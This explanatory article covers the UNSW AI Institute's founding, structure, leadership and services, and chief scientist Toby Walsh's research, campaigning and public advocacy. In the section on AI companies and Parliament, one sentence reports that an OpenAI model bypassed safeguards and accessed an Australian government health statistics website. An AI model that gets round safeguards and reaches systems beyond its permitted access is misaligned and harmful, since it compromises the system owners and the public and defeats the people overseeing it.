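# The UNSW AI Institute: founding, structure and Toby Walsh's role as chief scientist

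## What is the UNSW AI Institute, and why did the university set it up?

The UNSW AI Institute, or UNSW.ai, is the university-wide artificial intelligence institute of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, Australia. It links several hundred researchers who work on AI or use it in fields such as medicine and law. These researchers keep their posts in the university's faculties. UNSW launched the institute on 13 September 2022. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who by his own count had worked in AI for 40 years at the time, has been its chief scientist since the launch.

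UNSW was founded in 1949 and belongs to the Group of Eight, a coalition of research-intensive Australian universities. In 2022 it had 66,540 students and about 3,250 academic staff, according to UNSW's *2022 Annual Report* (2023). Its six faculties are Arts, Design & Architecture; Business; Engineering; Law & Justice; Medicine & Health; and Science. The report lists UNSW Canberra, the campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy that educates officer cadets, separately as a college. The university also has 44 schools, roughly equivalent to departments, and had 56 centres and institutes in 2022.

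The AI institute is a network that spans those departments. A law professor who joins it keeps the same dean and students. On the institute's home page, UNSW describes a body that "supports the endeavours" of more than 300 academics and over 50 research groups, labs and centres. By contrast, the nearby University of Technology Sydney (UTS) said in August 2020 that its own Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute would conduct a research programme under Jie Lu, a professor of machine learning, according to Technology Decisions' *UTS unveils Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2020). UNSW used the supporting model again a year after its AI launch, when it announced a climate risk institute for researchers in Science, Business and Law & Justice (UNSW, 2023).

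The institute's count of "over 300" covers people UNSW already employed, about one in eleven of its academics. It includes those who apply AI in their own discipline as well as those who invent methods. The Australian government's AI directory now gives "more than 350" in its entry *UNSW AI Institute*. UNSW Sydney (2025) used this generous way of counting when it called the institute Australia's largest AI research body. The figure is a fair guide to how much AI research goes on at UNSW, but not to the institute's size as an organisation.

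### The founding case

UNSW explained its reasons for setting up the institute most fully on an undated web page, *About us*. The page begins with AI work already under way at the university: better catalysts for hydrogen fuel, remote monitoring of Australia's coasts, mine safety, diagnosis from medical images, hospital safety and stress management. These subjects have little in common, but they can share techniques. Software that finds a tumour in a scan may use the same image-recognition methods as software that tracks a shoreline in aerial photographs, yet the people who write them may work in different faculties and never meet.

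UNSW counted over 300 such researchers, spread across more than a dozen centres, labs and facilities. Their work had "developed organically over time", without "a cohesive means to bring them all together". The proposed solution was an institute that would give researchers and students a forum, explain AI to the public and encourage debate about the technology's limits. It would also have a commercial arm to build AI systems for companies, governments and charities.

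The complaint is plausible for a university of this size, but *About us* offers no evidence for it, such as two groups duplicating each other's work, a lost grant, or a company that gave up looking for the right professor. It also doesn't compare the network with an alternative, like hiring more people into the school of computer science. The argument rests on the reasonable but unproven assumption that 300 people with related problems would do better if they knew one another.

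The text also reads like a proposal that was put online unfinished. Years after the launch, it still describes UNSW.ai in the future tense and the researchers as "currently" unconnected. At the foot are nine notes, some of them reminders to the writer, such as "Some measure of employability - contact MORRI" and "Robocup results". Only the ninth has a matching number in the text, beside a sentence about AI and the law. The other eight probably belonged to an earlier passage, since cut, that based its argument on UNSW's place in the university rankings, its research fellowships and its record with start-ups. So *About us* is good evidence of what the founders intended, but it doesn't show what the institute went on to do.

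### Thirteen aims

The same page lists 13 aims, five of which concern research inside the university. UNSW wanted the institute to promote excellent research in AI, foster work across disciplines, connect the existing centres and labs, build a "community of practice" (people in the same line of work who share know-how) and coordinate bids for research money. In practice, the first four mean introductions, seminars and workshops. UNSW's events list for the institute includes a workshop on AI for 6G communications in November 2022 and two in May 2023, one on machine learning in cardiovascular research and the other on AI for renewable energy.

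Coordinating grant bids is a more concrete job, because the largest grants go to teams. In 2022 the Australian Research Council, a federal funding agency, awarded UNSW $94.5 million, of which $35 million went to a single centre for carbon science. A bid on that scale needs people from several fields and somebody to recruit them. An institute that kept track of who was doing what could find a statistician or lawyer for a team that lacked one, and could keep two UNSW groups from competing for the same grant.

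One of the institute's aims concerns teaching. It is to promote AI in courses across the university, including through "work-integrated learning", meaning placements and projects with employers that form part of a degree. For example, an architecture student might spend a term on an AI project at a design firm. Because the faculties run the courses, the institute could advise and persuade them but make few teaching decisions itself.

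Two of the institute's thirteen aims concern the public. One is to take part in legal, policy and public discussion of AI's benefits and problems. For academics, that means advising governments on draft rules, talking to journalists and speaking to non-specialists. The events list for May 2023 includes an evening on "AI and Tomorrow's Lawyers" and a session titled "Who's Afraid of AI?". The other aim is to help coordinate and join work on standards, which are technical documents in which committees of experts agree on terms, tests and good practice, and which companies and regulators then adopt. This is the most tentative of the aims, because UNSW wanted the institute to do such work only "where appropriate".

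The institute was also meant to raise UNSW's profile in AI, form partnerships in Australia and abroad, and serve as an "easy to find front door" for outsiders. A company that does not know which of UNSW's 44 schools can help with an AI problem can contact the institute, which finds the right people. UNSW's 2025 partnership with the financial services company AMP follows this pattern, with the institute coordinating experts from Engineering, Business and Law & Justice.

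The last two aims are commercial. One is to turn research into products, by licensing an invention or building a system for a paying partner. The other is to encourage staff and students to start companies, which involves training, early funding and introductions to investors. UNSW already had a programme for this, UNSW Founders, which was helping more than 200 start-ups a year, and in 2021 the university supported 10 of the 69 companies that grew out of public research across Australia. It also had an office for work placements and a Centre for Ideas that ran public talks. For several of its aims, then, the institute would add AI expertise to a service that somebody else ran. This division of labour makes sense, but it makes it hard to tell afterwards which results belong to the institute, especially since none of the aims comes with a target, a date or the name of a person responsible.

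### From interim institute to launch

The institute was already working with outside organisations at least four months before its launch. On 2 and 3 May 2022 it ran a symposium at Sydney's Powerhouse Museum, together with the museum and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It covered how small and medium-sized businesses could use AI, cybersecurity and computer modelling, and manage the risks. UNSW's account of the event, *The AI, Cyber, Modelling and Simulation for SME growth Symposium* (2022), identifies Haris Aziz as the institute's interim director. Aziz closed the symposium with a panel that included the chief executive of the Gradient Institute, which does research on responsible AI, and a research director from Bionic Vision Technologies.

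Haris Aziz is a computer scientist who studies the mathematics of collective decisions, such as how to divide goods fairly among people who want different things. His UNSW staff profile, *Dr Haris Aziz*, describes him as the institute's founding director. Others have since held the post.

The launch took place on the Kensington campus, with Wilson da Silva as master of ceremonies. According to *UNSW launches Artificial Intelligence Institute* (Berry, 2022), published by the university's own news service, the attendees included Stela Solar, director of the National AI Centre; Ian Oppermann, chief data scientist at the New South Wales Department of Customer Service; and Peter Bartlett, head of research at Google Australia. The National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the use of AI by business, was then part of Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm.

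Aziz said the "main consideration" in setting up the institute was to build on the university's strengths and to "make it easier for the world to engage with us". He wanted researchers in AI, machine learning and data science to have more effect together than they had separately, and he saw medicine as the obvious place to start. By his figures, private investors worldwide had put $28.9 billion into AI for health and medicine over five years. UNSW groups were already working on biomedical screening and on treatments tailored to individual patients.

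Vice-Chancellor Attila Brungs put more weight on discussion. He described a forum for researchers and students that would explain to the wider community what AI could do for it and encourage debate about the technology's "use and limitations, including appropriate regulation". Walsh spoke of AI moving from the laboratory into homes, offices and factories, and said the institute should help with that move while making sure that "AI is deployed responsibly". These aims are compatible up to a point, but an institute that sells AI systems to outside partners and also leads public debate on the limits of AI may have to criticise a customer. None of the three men addressed this in the statements UNSW published.

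Victor Dominello, the state's minister for customer service and digital government, wanted to make New South Wales "the Australian home of responsible AI" and linked this to economic growth. Berry quoted him but did not list him among the attendees. The UNSW AI Institute (2022) allotted three minutes to "a welcome message" from him in the provisional programme it posted on Eventbrite, so he may have sent his remarks in.

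According to that programme, the rest of the day was to include research talks, posters by the institute's researchers, a demonstration by the university's robot football team, and a panel with speakers from Google, the chip maker NVIDIA, the design software company Canva and the consultancy Deloitte. Berry's report does not mention the panel.

In the trade press coverage of the launch, iTnews' *UNSW launches AI institute* and Inside State Government's *UNSW launches AI Institute* carried the same quotations as Berry, and AuManufacturing's *UNSW AI Institute launched* credited its guest list to a university statement. UNSW had sent out that list beforehand. CSIRO Alumni's *UNSW AI Institute launch* (2022) includes an extract from a release of 12 September, the day before the event, which lists the same names in the future tense. All of this coverage therefore goes back to UNSW, and none of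 the reporters added a figure for the institute's budget or staff.

### Who decided, and with what money

It is harder to establish who decided to found the institute. Brungs became Vice-Chancellor on 31 January 2022, and by early May the institute had a name and an interim director, so he either moved fast or inherited a plan. He had previously been Vice-Chancellor of UTS, as he mentioned in UNSW's *2021 Annual Report* (2023), and UTS had had an AI institute since 2020. Neither he nor Aziz mentioned UTS in the launch statements, and the timing alone is not enough to show whether he brought the idea with him.

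UNSW's governing Council approved money in 2022 for cloud computing, campus wi-fi, a student information system and a large health research building. The *2022 Annual Report* does not list the AI institute among the Council's approvals or mention it in its review of the year's research. But the staff newsletter, Inside UNSW's *Edition 17 2022* (2022), reported the launch eight days after it happened, and the Vice-Chancellor's message in the same issue had "AI Instituted" in its title.

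The annual report gives sums for other research bodies, including $15 million for a decarbonisation hub and $45 million to extend a solar energy centre, but neither the launch statements nor the review of the year gives one for the AI institute. The most likely explanation is that it cost too little to need Council's approval, since the faculties were already paying the researchers, leaving only a small office, some part-time leadership and a programme of events to fund. A low cost would also have suited UNSW, which ran an underlying loss of $118.1 million in 2022. The plans for a commercial arm and joint grant bids suggest that the founders expected at least some of the institute's later money to come from outside the university.

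## How is the institute organised, and who has led it?

The institute consists mostly of groups that UNSW already had. These are labs, centres and hubs that belong to the faculties and that the institute lists as affiliates. In January 2026 the institute's *Affiliate groups* page had 48 entries, each with an academic contact. Engineering had 25 of them, UNSW Canberra six, Science five, Arts, Design & Architecture five, Law & Justice two, and Business and Medicine & Health one each. Two more belong to the Mark Wainwright Analytical Centre, which runs shared laboratory equipment. The institute lists the last one, iCinema, only under "UNSW".

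Every faculty appears, as UNSW claims, though some have only one entry. Aziz had picked out medicine as the obvious place to start, but Medicine & Health has only the Centre for Big Data Research in Health. The count understates the medical work somewhat, because Engineering has a hub for health sensors and Science has a genomics centre. Business has only the Business AI Lab, which studies how companies can use AI to innovate. UNSW Canberra has more entries than Law, Business and Medicine combined, including a Defence Research Institute whose contact is a vice admiral. The entries range from one professor's lab to national research centres, so Engineering's 25 entries don't mean that it has half the people.

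The institute defines an AI group broadly. Roughly a third of the 48 groups have names that refer to AI, robotics, data science or a related field. The rest include a centre for astrobiology, a partnership on harmful algae and a laboratory for microscopic machines. Their members may well use machine learning, but so do many scientists now, so the list is a poor guide to how many groups work mainly on AI.

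Few of the groups have safety, law or ethics as their main subject. Going by their names and fields, four do:

- the Allens Hub for Technology, Law & Innovation
- the Australasian Legal Information Institute, which puts laws and court decisions online
- the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society
- UNSW Canberra's Trusted Autonomy Group, which works on machines that can act alone and still deserve people's trust

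Including the university's cyber security institute would bring the number of dedicated safety groups to five. That is a small share of the list for a body that puts "responsible" first when it describes the AI it wants. But researchers elsewhere on the list also work on safety. Flora Salim, who runs a computing lab in Engineering, has fairness and trustworthy AI among her interests, according to CRUISE's *Prof Flora Salim (Group Leader)*. The count is therefore better evidence of how few dedicated groups UNSW has than of how many of its people think about safety.

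The list has barely changed in two years. A copy UNSW had online in 2024 has the same 48 entries, except that the Business AI Lab was then called the Business School AI Hub. Either no group joined or left in that time, or nobody updated the page.

UNSW's published figures for the institute's size are hard to reconcile. The list roughly supports the home page's figure of 50 groups, so UNSW may have counted only the big centres when it wrote "over a dozen" on the founding page. UNSW kept the figure of 300 people on the home page from May 2024 to March 2026, but cited "over 350 researchers and 50+ labs" in an August 2025 job advertisement. The extra 50 people could be new staff in the same groups or the result of a looser count.

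### Joining the institute

Individuals can join the institute in one of three classes. The UNSW AI Institute's *AI Institute Membership Guide* sets out the terms:

| Class | Who can join | What they get | What the institute asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full member | Active researchers whose work fits the institute's themes | Help with grants and partnerships, a place on the website, training, priority invitations | Credit in papers, grants and talks; attendance at events; work across disciplines; news for its reports |
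| Associate member | People with a UNSW email address, including research students | Events, funding news, publicity, joint projects; training for research students only | Staying in touch; credit where appropriate |
| Friend | People from industry, government or other research bodies, and the interested public | Events, funding news, a route to joint research | Active engagement; advocacy for the institute |

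Full and associate members apply on a form, need the institute's approval, and can leave at any time. The guide mentions no fee or minimum hours. Full members differ from other members mainly in the help they get with grants and partnerships, which is also the most expensive benefit for the institute to provide.

A statistician in Medicine & Health, for example, might spend 40% of her working time on research, building models to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. She fills in the form, and once the institute approves her, it lists her on its website. When she wants a computer scientist and a privacy lawyer for a grant application, the institute can introduce her to both and help with the bid. In return, she credits the institute in the resulting papers, attends its events and sends it her news. Her faculty still pays her salary and sets her teaching.

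Under UNSW's *Centres and Institutes Procedure* (2022), however, an academic's total commitments to centres and institutes should not exceed the time she has for research. If she has already promised a day and a half a week to the Centre for Big Data Research in Health, she has half a day a week left for the AI institute.

These terms suit a network because they require almost nothing of a busy academic. They also mean that the institute may have contributed very little to a paper that credits it. The statistician might have written the same paper without joining, and her faculty and research centre can also claim it.

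### Directors and deputies

The institute has had at least three directors. Haris Aziz was interim director in 2022. Michael Thielscher later became director, and Sue Keay succeeded him around February 2025.

The dates of Thielscher's time as director are unclear. Brookes called him the institute's previous director when reporting Keay's arrival in *Gig Guide*, a column about new appointments on the news site InnovationAus, but didn't say when he had started. Thielscher's UNSW staff profile doesn't mention the post, and the institute's home page named no director in May 2024. He therefore served at some time between late 2022 and early 2025. Some pages about Aziz add to the confusion. *Bio*, a text on his personal website that he wrote for people introducing his talks, is out of date and still lists him as director.

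Aziz and Thielscher were UNSW computer scientists when they took the job. Thielscher works on how machines can represent knowledge and reason with it. He co-created FluxPlayer, which won the 2006 world championship in general game playing, where software receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to work out how to play it.

Keay has a different background, with a doctorate in earth sciences and an MBA, and she founded Robotics Australia Group, which represents the country's robotics industry, according to UNSW's *Dr Sue Keay*. She moved from Queensland to take the post after two decades of research and advocacy in robotics. UNSW had plenty of professors who could have run the institute, so choosing someone known for building up an industry suggests it wanted a director who would spend much of her time working with companies and governments. She was still in charge in June 2026, when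 Brungs (2026) called her "head of our AI Institute" in a speech to Sydney business people.

The deputy directors have combined the role with senior jobs elsewhere in the university. Salim holds a chair in digital transport in the School of Computer Science and Engineering, and her page at CRUISE, her research group, also lists her as Deputy Director of the institute. In May 2025, Alex Antic became both a deputy director of the institute and head of AI strategy at UNSW Canberra. Everingham (2025) reported in *The Gig Guide* that he had spent 20 years in universities, government, insurance, banking and consulting. The institute can't give orders inside a faculty, so it needs the senior allies that such appointments provide. But a deputy who also has a lab or a strategy to run has limited time for the institute.

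Mary-Anne Williams, a professor in the Business School, was the deputy director with the strongest links to companies. In 2022 she founded the Business AI Lab, the school's only group affiliated with the institute, and she led it until 2026. On 18 May 2026 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia named her its chief AI scientist, which the bank described as the first such post at an Australian lender. Sunny reported for Reuters that she was still deputy director of the institute at the time. Her UNSW profile now lists her as "previously" deputy director, and the Business School has lost her too.

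### The External Advisory Board

The institute also has a panel of outside advisers. In February 2026 the UNSW AI Institute's *External Advisory Board* page had eight named members:

- Aurelie Jacquet, chair of the AI committee at Standards Australia, which writes the country's technical standards
- Ros Dubs, a non-executive director of the submarine builder ASC and of SmartSat, a space research body
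- Ian Oppermann, chief data scientist of New South Wales
- Brian Hanlon of DST, the defence department's research arm
- Connie Merlino of FB Rice, a firm of patent attorneys
- Anthony Cohn, a professor at the University of Leeds
- Christopher Manning, a professor at Stanford University
- Angela Kim, an ambassador for the network Women in AI

The board is a sensible mix for the founding aims. Jacquet could help with standards and Merlino with patents, and Manning is one of the best-known researchers on how computers process language. Nobody on the board represents a consumer group, a union or patients, although the institute aims to lead public debate on what AI should be used for.

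There are good reasons to doubt that the board's page is current. It lists the chair only as "CSIRO's Data61", an organisation, whereas a board with an active chair would normally name the person. It has the same eight people with the same job titles as in May 2024, although boards do sometimes keep their members for that long. It also gives no terms of office, meeting dates or advice. The page is reasonable evidence of whom the institute recruited, but weak evidence that they still meet.

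### Who the institute answers to

The advisers have no formal power over the institute. Under UNSW's 2022 rules, every centre and institute must have one host faculty or division, even when its members come from all over the university. The institute has its own accounts but is not a separate legal entity, so it can't employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name, and a company that hires it contracts with UNSW.

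UNSW sets up each centre or institute for three, five or seven years, with milestones and performance indicators. Each one sends an annual report by the end of April to either the dean of its host faculty or the chair of a steering committee. A review panel, with at least one expert from outside the university, later judges the results, and a deputy vice-chancellor decides whether to renew the centre or institute, extend it for up to two years or close it. If the AI institute's term began in 2022, it would end in 2025, 2027 or 2029. Under these rules, the institute should also have written targets, although its published aims include none.

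The Faculty of Engineering almost certainly hosts the institute. In 2024 the faculty's website carried the institute's list of groups, its events and its advisory board. In August 2025 the faculty advertised for a project officer to work at the institute, which UNSW described in the advertisement as "pan-university". The permanent, full-time job paid $103,866 to $110,801 and combined project coordination with support for the director. The officer would report to Keay.

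Keay's own reporting line is less clear. Under the rules, her annual report would go to either the dean of Engineering or a steering committee, depending on the institute's size and scope. A committee seems more likely for a body that spans the whole university. The difference matters to the smaller faculties because a committee could give Law or Medicine a say in where the institute spends its time, while a dean of Engineering has good reason to care about the 25 groups in Engineering.

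UNSW IT, the department responsible for computer systems, and not the institute, runs the university's own use of AI. In January 2026 the department was recruiting a Head of AI Ecosystem. According to UNSW's *Head of AI Ecosystem*, the new manager would report to the Director Innovation Enablement and take charge of a strategy for AI in teaching, research and administration. The duties would include choosing AI platforms, training staff and overseeing rules for ethical use. Two months later, according to UNSW's *Technology Manager AI*, the department advertised for a manager who would run AI systems on Microsoft and Amazon software and report to the Head of AI Ecosystem.

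The institute is meant to support people who study or build AI, and IT to supply the AI tools that staff and students use, but their work overlaps. The Head of AI Ecosystem is also supposed to build communities of practice, bring researchers from different faculties together, work with outside partners and look for funding, all of which were among the institute's founding aims. A lecturer who wants to start a cross-faculty group on AI in teaching could reasonably go to either the institute or IT. UNSW didn't mention the institute in the job advertisement, so the two may have to settle the boundary between themselves.

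## What does Toby Walsh do as chief scientist?

Toby Walsh is the institute's senior scientist and its best-known public speaker, while the director runs it day to day. He already had the title at the launch in September 2022. Berry called him chief scientist in her report of the event but didn't say when or how UNSW had appointed him, or what his duties would be. He and Haris Aziz, then the interim director, shared a slot in the launch programme to introduce the institute. Walsh has remained chief scientist through the changes of director since then.

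On its home page, UNSW says Sue Keay and Walsh lead the institute together. Keay, who is responsible for staff and annual reports, seems to hold the practical authority. Walsh's post carries scientific standing, which he uses mostly in public.

He has clearly done some of this work in the institute's name. He appeared as its chief scientist on UNSW's podcast episode *Engineering the Future of Artificial Intelligence* with Stela Solar, then head of the National AI Centre. In June 2023 he argued for regulation like the European Union's AI Act in an article for the Hong Kong magazine AsiaGlobal Online, whose page *Toby Walsh* gives the institute as his affiliation. In 2024 he took part in a conversation and a podcast for the institute on the "economy of algorithms", and joined its event with Kate Crawford, who writes about AI's social and environmental costs.

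Walsh's web page, *Toby Walsh*, lists more than 100 talks and interviews for the first seven months of 2026, and none of the entries names the institute as host. Most are for radio and television, including 13 interviews on 15 July alone, and most of the rest are for writers' festivals, libraries and professional bodies. The list doesn't show how he was introduced, so some audiences may still have heard the institute's name. One of the institute's founding aims was to take part in public discussion of AI, so it benefits from a chief scientist who was already doing so. But he would probably have given most of these interviews without the title.

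### His research

Walsh studied mathematics and theoretical physics at Cambridge and took his doctorate in AI at Edinburgh. He later became scientific director of NICTA, Australia's national information technology research centre, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Toby Walsh on computational social choice* (2014). NICTA has since become part of CSIRO's Data61, where Walsh is an adjunct fellow. At UNSW he is a Scientia Professor, a title the university gives to leading researchers. He also holds a Laureate Fellowship, one of the Australian Research Council's most senior fellowships, for research on trustworthy AI.

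Walsh made his name in three related fields. In constraint programming, the user states the rules a solution must obey, and a general-purpose program searches for one. A haulage firm, for example, might require that every truck stay under its weight limit and return before the driver's shift ends. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Computational social choice, as the research community COMSOC defines it, is the design and analysis of methods for collective decision making, such as voting rules.

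All three involve searching through a huge number of possibilities. A formula with 50 variables has 2<sup>50</sup> combinations of true and false, more than a quadrillion, yet a good program can often tell immediately whether any of them satisfies it. In some of his early work, much of it with the computer scientist Ian Gent, Walsh studied which problems are hard in practice. Suppose a computer generates random formulas made up of conditions that each involve three variables. If a large formula has fewer than about 4.3 conditions per variable, it almost always has a solution, and a program can usually find one quickly. With many more conditions, it almost never has one, and contradictions turn up early. The hardest cases lie near the boundary. Physicists study similar sudden changes, such as water freezing, which is why academies credit Walsh with bringing ideas from statistical physics into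 AI.

He later took the same approach to elections. Theorists had shown that under some voting rules it can be extremely hard to calculate how a group should vote tactically to elect its candidate, and some hoped this difficulty would protect elections from manipulation. In work published in 2009, Walsh tested this idea on the veto rule, under which each voter rejects one candidate, and found that the calculation was usually easy. It became hard only when the election was finely balanced and the other votes were strongly correlated, and even then a single independent voter was enough to make it easy.

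Walsh's algorithms are in the leading commercial and open-source toolkits for such problems, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Toby Walsh*. *Scientia Professor Toby Walsh*, from the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, which elected him in 2024, says his methods have cut costs and carbon emissions for companies that route trucks, though it gives no figures. More recently he has worked on matching donated organs to patients. Walsh notes that Google Scholar ranks him first in the world for constraints, satisfiability and computational social choice. Those rankings are a rough guide, because they compare citations only among researchers who chose the same label for their own profiles.

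This record easily justifies the title of chief scientist, but it is mostly in logic and optimisation. The recent boom in AI comes from machine learning, in which programs learn from data, and Walsh is known more for commenting on chatbots than for building them. The institute covers both kinds of AI, so he is a specialist in only some of the fields he speaks for, though he is well informed about the others.

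### The Algorithmic Decision Theory group

Walsh also founded and co-leads the Algorithmic Decision Theory group, which belongs to the institute's network. UNSW's *Algorithmic Decision Theory* lists him as "Founder and co-Group Leader" and Aziz as group leader, which is also how Aziz describes himself. The institute's list of affiliates gives Walsh as the group's contact. An older biography, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Professor Toby Walsh FAAS*, describes him as leading the group at Data61. The group's former interns include people who came through NICTA as early as 2013, so the group is at least nine years older than the institute.

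The group works on decisions that affect several people who want different things and may hide what they want. In November 2026 it had nine staff and seven doctoral students, who study voting, how to match people with places or partners, and how to divide goods fairly.

In fair division, such questions quickly become difficult. Two people can share a cake without envy if one cuts it and the other chooses. The first has a reason to cut pieces that seem equal to her, and the second takes the one he prefers, so neither would rather have the other's share. This method fails with more people. In 2016 Aziz and Simon Mackenzie, who is also in the group, published the first procedure that works for any number of people and finishes within a fixed number of steps. They proved that the number of steps is at most a tower of six *n*'s, each the exponent of the one below, where *n* is the number of people.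 Even for three people, that limit is too large to write out. The proof settled an old question in mathematics, but the procedure isn't practical for sharing a cake.

The institute's first director and its chief scientist came from the same lab, so they probably planned the institute together, though this doesn't explain who chose them.

### Autonomous weapons

Outside his research, Walsh is best known for campaigning against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. His main concern is scale, because a single programmer could direct thousands of these weapons to massacre civilians, whereas a ruler who relies on soldiers has to recruit, feed and persuade them, and some may refuse. In 2015 he helped release an open letter, which more than 20,000 people signed. According to the letter, autonomous weapons would need no rare materials, so factories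 could make them cheaply, an arms race would follow, and terrorists and dictators would soon be able to buy them.

In November 2017 he organised a letter to Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, asking the government to work towards an international ban. More than 100 AI researchers in Australia signed it.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made perhaps the most serious case against a ban on autonomous weapons. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot has none of these feelings and can risk holding its fire, since nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. If robots came to obey the laws of war better than people do, he argues, a ban would lead to more innocent deaths. Walsh has replied that nobody knows how to build a robot that behaves ethically in battle, and that even if somebody did, an enemy could hack it.

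Walsh's reply about ethics could weaken with time, because software is getting better at telling a rifle from a walking stick. The worry about scale doesn't depend on the machines making mistakes. A dictator could use a weapon with perfect aim to kill exactly the people he wanted dead, and Arkin's argument doesn't address that case because he assumes an army that wants to obey the law. A ban might not stop the dictator either, but it could make the weapons harder to buy.

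In 2022, Russia indefinitely banned 121 Australians, including Walsh, from entering the country. He attributes the ban to his campaigning, which had included criticism of the Russian military's use of AI. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014, but by the end of November 2026 they had not agreed on a binding treaty.

Walsh began this campaign years before the institute existed, and he speaks for himself in it. Adopting his position would be awkward for the institute because its affiliates include a defence research institute and its listed advisers include a member of the defence department's research arm.

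### *God AI*

Walsh's sixth book for general readers, *God AI*, came out in Australia on 1 September 2026. It is about machines more intelligent than people, and whether they could end human life. Bill Browne's review in The Point, *Build God, then we'll talk* (2026), sets out the book's argument. Walsh starts from the brain, a lump of fatty tissue that uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. If that can think, he sees no reason in principle why silicon chips shouldn't. He also gives reasons for doubt, such as that nobody expects bees to create something cleverer than a bee. On balance he expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within a lifetime, and thinks it could cause human extinction.

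Walsh argues that many AI enthusiasts overrate intelligence and pay too little attention to power when they consider what makes an intelligence dangerous. Large companies such as Apple can already do things that no individual can, like making an iPhone. On this view, it matters a great deal who controls an advanced AI and what they allow it to do, as well as how clever it is.

Browne recommended the book but found two weaknesses. Its longest chapter covers remote threats such as cobalt bombs but gives too little space to the wars and famines that could kill millions without ending the species. Walsh also links fear of extinction by AI to a set of ideologies popular among "white male geeks", and seems to dismiss their views for that reason, though he shares the fear. The second criticism damages the argument more, because who holds a belief doesn't determine whether it is true.

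*God AI* is darker than *The Shortest History of AI*, which Walsh published the year before. In his review of the earlier book, André Dao described Walsh as "unequivocal in his faith" that AI would match human intelligence and ultimately benefit humanity. In the American publisher's summary of *God AI* on NetGalley, disaster and great benefit are both "very real possibilities". Walsh also acknowledged existential dangers in the earlier book, so the change may be more in emphasis than in opinion. The author's note quoted by the bookseller Book Hero mentions his post at the institute, but the argument is his own rather than the institute's.

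### AI companies and Parliament

Walsh argued for regulating AI in a televised speech at the National Press Club in Canberra on 25 February 2026. He asked why Australia should expect to benefit from AI without the new laws that other countries were introducing. He compared AI with social media, which governments had left alone for years before Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts (UNSW, *'Dangerously unprepared'*, 2026).

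He criticised Meta, Google and OpenAI by name. Citing Meta's internal documents, he said that a tenth of its 2024 revenue, more than US$16 billion, came from advertisements for scams and banned goods. He accused Google of drawing readers away from news websites with AI summaries, and AI developers of stealing books, including his own, to train their models. He was angriest about OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, an American teenager who killed himself, are suing the company over its chatbot's alleged part in his death. Walsh said "I hope they win", according to Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms*.

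The government held that existing laws could deal with most of these harms. Walsh answered that Parliament had already needed a new law to criminalise the sharing of fake nude images. The example only partly supports him, because it shows that old laws leave gaps but also that Parliament can close one without a general law on AI. His stronger point is that a government that waits for each harm to appear will keep acting only after people have been hurt.

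Walsh also wanted more public money for AI. He said Canada had invested about six times as much as Australia over five years, and Singapore 15 times as much. Per person, that is roughly four times as much for Canada and more than 60 times as much for Singapore.

Walsh's frustration came partly from serving as one of 12 experts on a temporary group that advised the government on AI. He said the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice. It had then planned a permanent advisory board, spent $188,000 choosing 12 nominees from 275 applicants, and dropped the idea in August 2025. It decided instead to set up a $30 million AI Safety Institute inside the industry department. Walsh welcomed the institute but still wanted independent advisers. A safety institute can employ people to test AI systems, but outside experts are freer to tell a minister that a policy is wrong. Walsh promised that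 he and his colleagues from the temporary group would now give their advice in public.

Information Age introduced Walsh as the institute's chief scientist, while UNSW called him a Scientia Professor. The university publicised the speech on its news site even though he had attacked Google, whose head of research in Australia had attended the institute's launch. This suggests that UNSW doesn't expect him to avoid criticising companies the institute might want as partners.

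In July 2026, Walsh told SBS News for *'Literally terrifying'* that the public was relying on OpenAI's "goodwill" to learn what its models were doing, and called for tougher controls and oversight. An OpenAI model had also bypassed safeguards and gained access to an Australian government website for health statistics. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company admitted on 6 October that it had handled the incident badly. That day, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

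In an opinion piece in The Guardian on 7 October, Walsh wrote that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. Walsh himself appeared before the committee on 21 October. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam of Tasmania, demanded to know why Walsh hadn't given members those questions.

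Duniam had a point, because hard questions are most useful to a committee before the witness arrives. Still, questioning witnesses is the committee's job, and its members could have asked Walsh or another expert for help. Walsh's February promise to give advice in public may explain why he went to a newspaper. But it was the government that had ignored his private advice, and a parliamentary committee might have treated him better.

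The opinion piece was his own, and Brookes described him as a UNSW professor. Walsh was asking Parliament to be harder on OpenAI, which has an agreement with UNSW.

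## What does the institute offer industry, government and the public?

In its agreement with OpenAI, UNSW is the buyer. The institute's founders also wanted the university to sell AI systems to outside partners.

### Services for industry

The institute advertises in the AI Directory, a list of AI suppliers that the National AI Centre publishes for businesses. In its entry, UNSW offers consulting, training for executives, and joint research that leads to a prototype.

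Suppose a freight company wants to predict when its trucks will break down. As consultants, the institute's researchers would identify where AI could save the company the most money and draw up a plan for introducing it. In a joint project, they would build a prototype with the company's engineers and test it on part of the fleet. In the training, managers would learn what the system can't do and when to overrule it. The company would probably still need someone else to turn the prototype into software for daily use, since academics rarely maintain a product for years.

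UNSW's entry lists no prices, clients or finished projects. It mentions work on medical diagnosis, the security of critical infrastructure and national policy, but not who commissioned it. The National AI Centre invites organisations to nominate themselves for the directory, so the listing shows that the institute wants business clients but isn't evidence that the government has tested its services.

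According to the entry, an AI Solutions Lab also helps turn research into practical benefits. This may be the commercial arm that the founders planned. But UNSW doesn't describe the Lab's staff, premises or any system it has built, and the name is hard to find elsewhere. The institute's researchers work for the faculties, so the Lab may just be a label for whichever of them take on a job.

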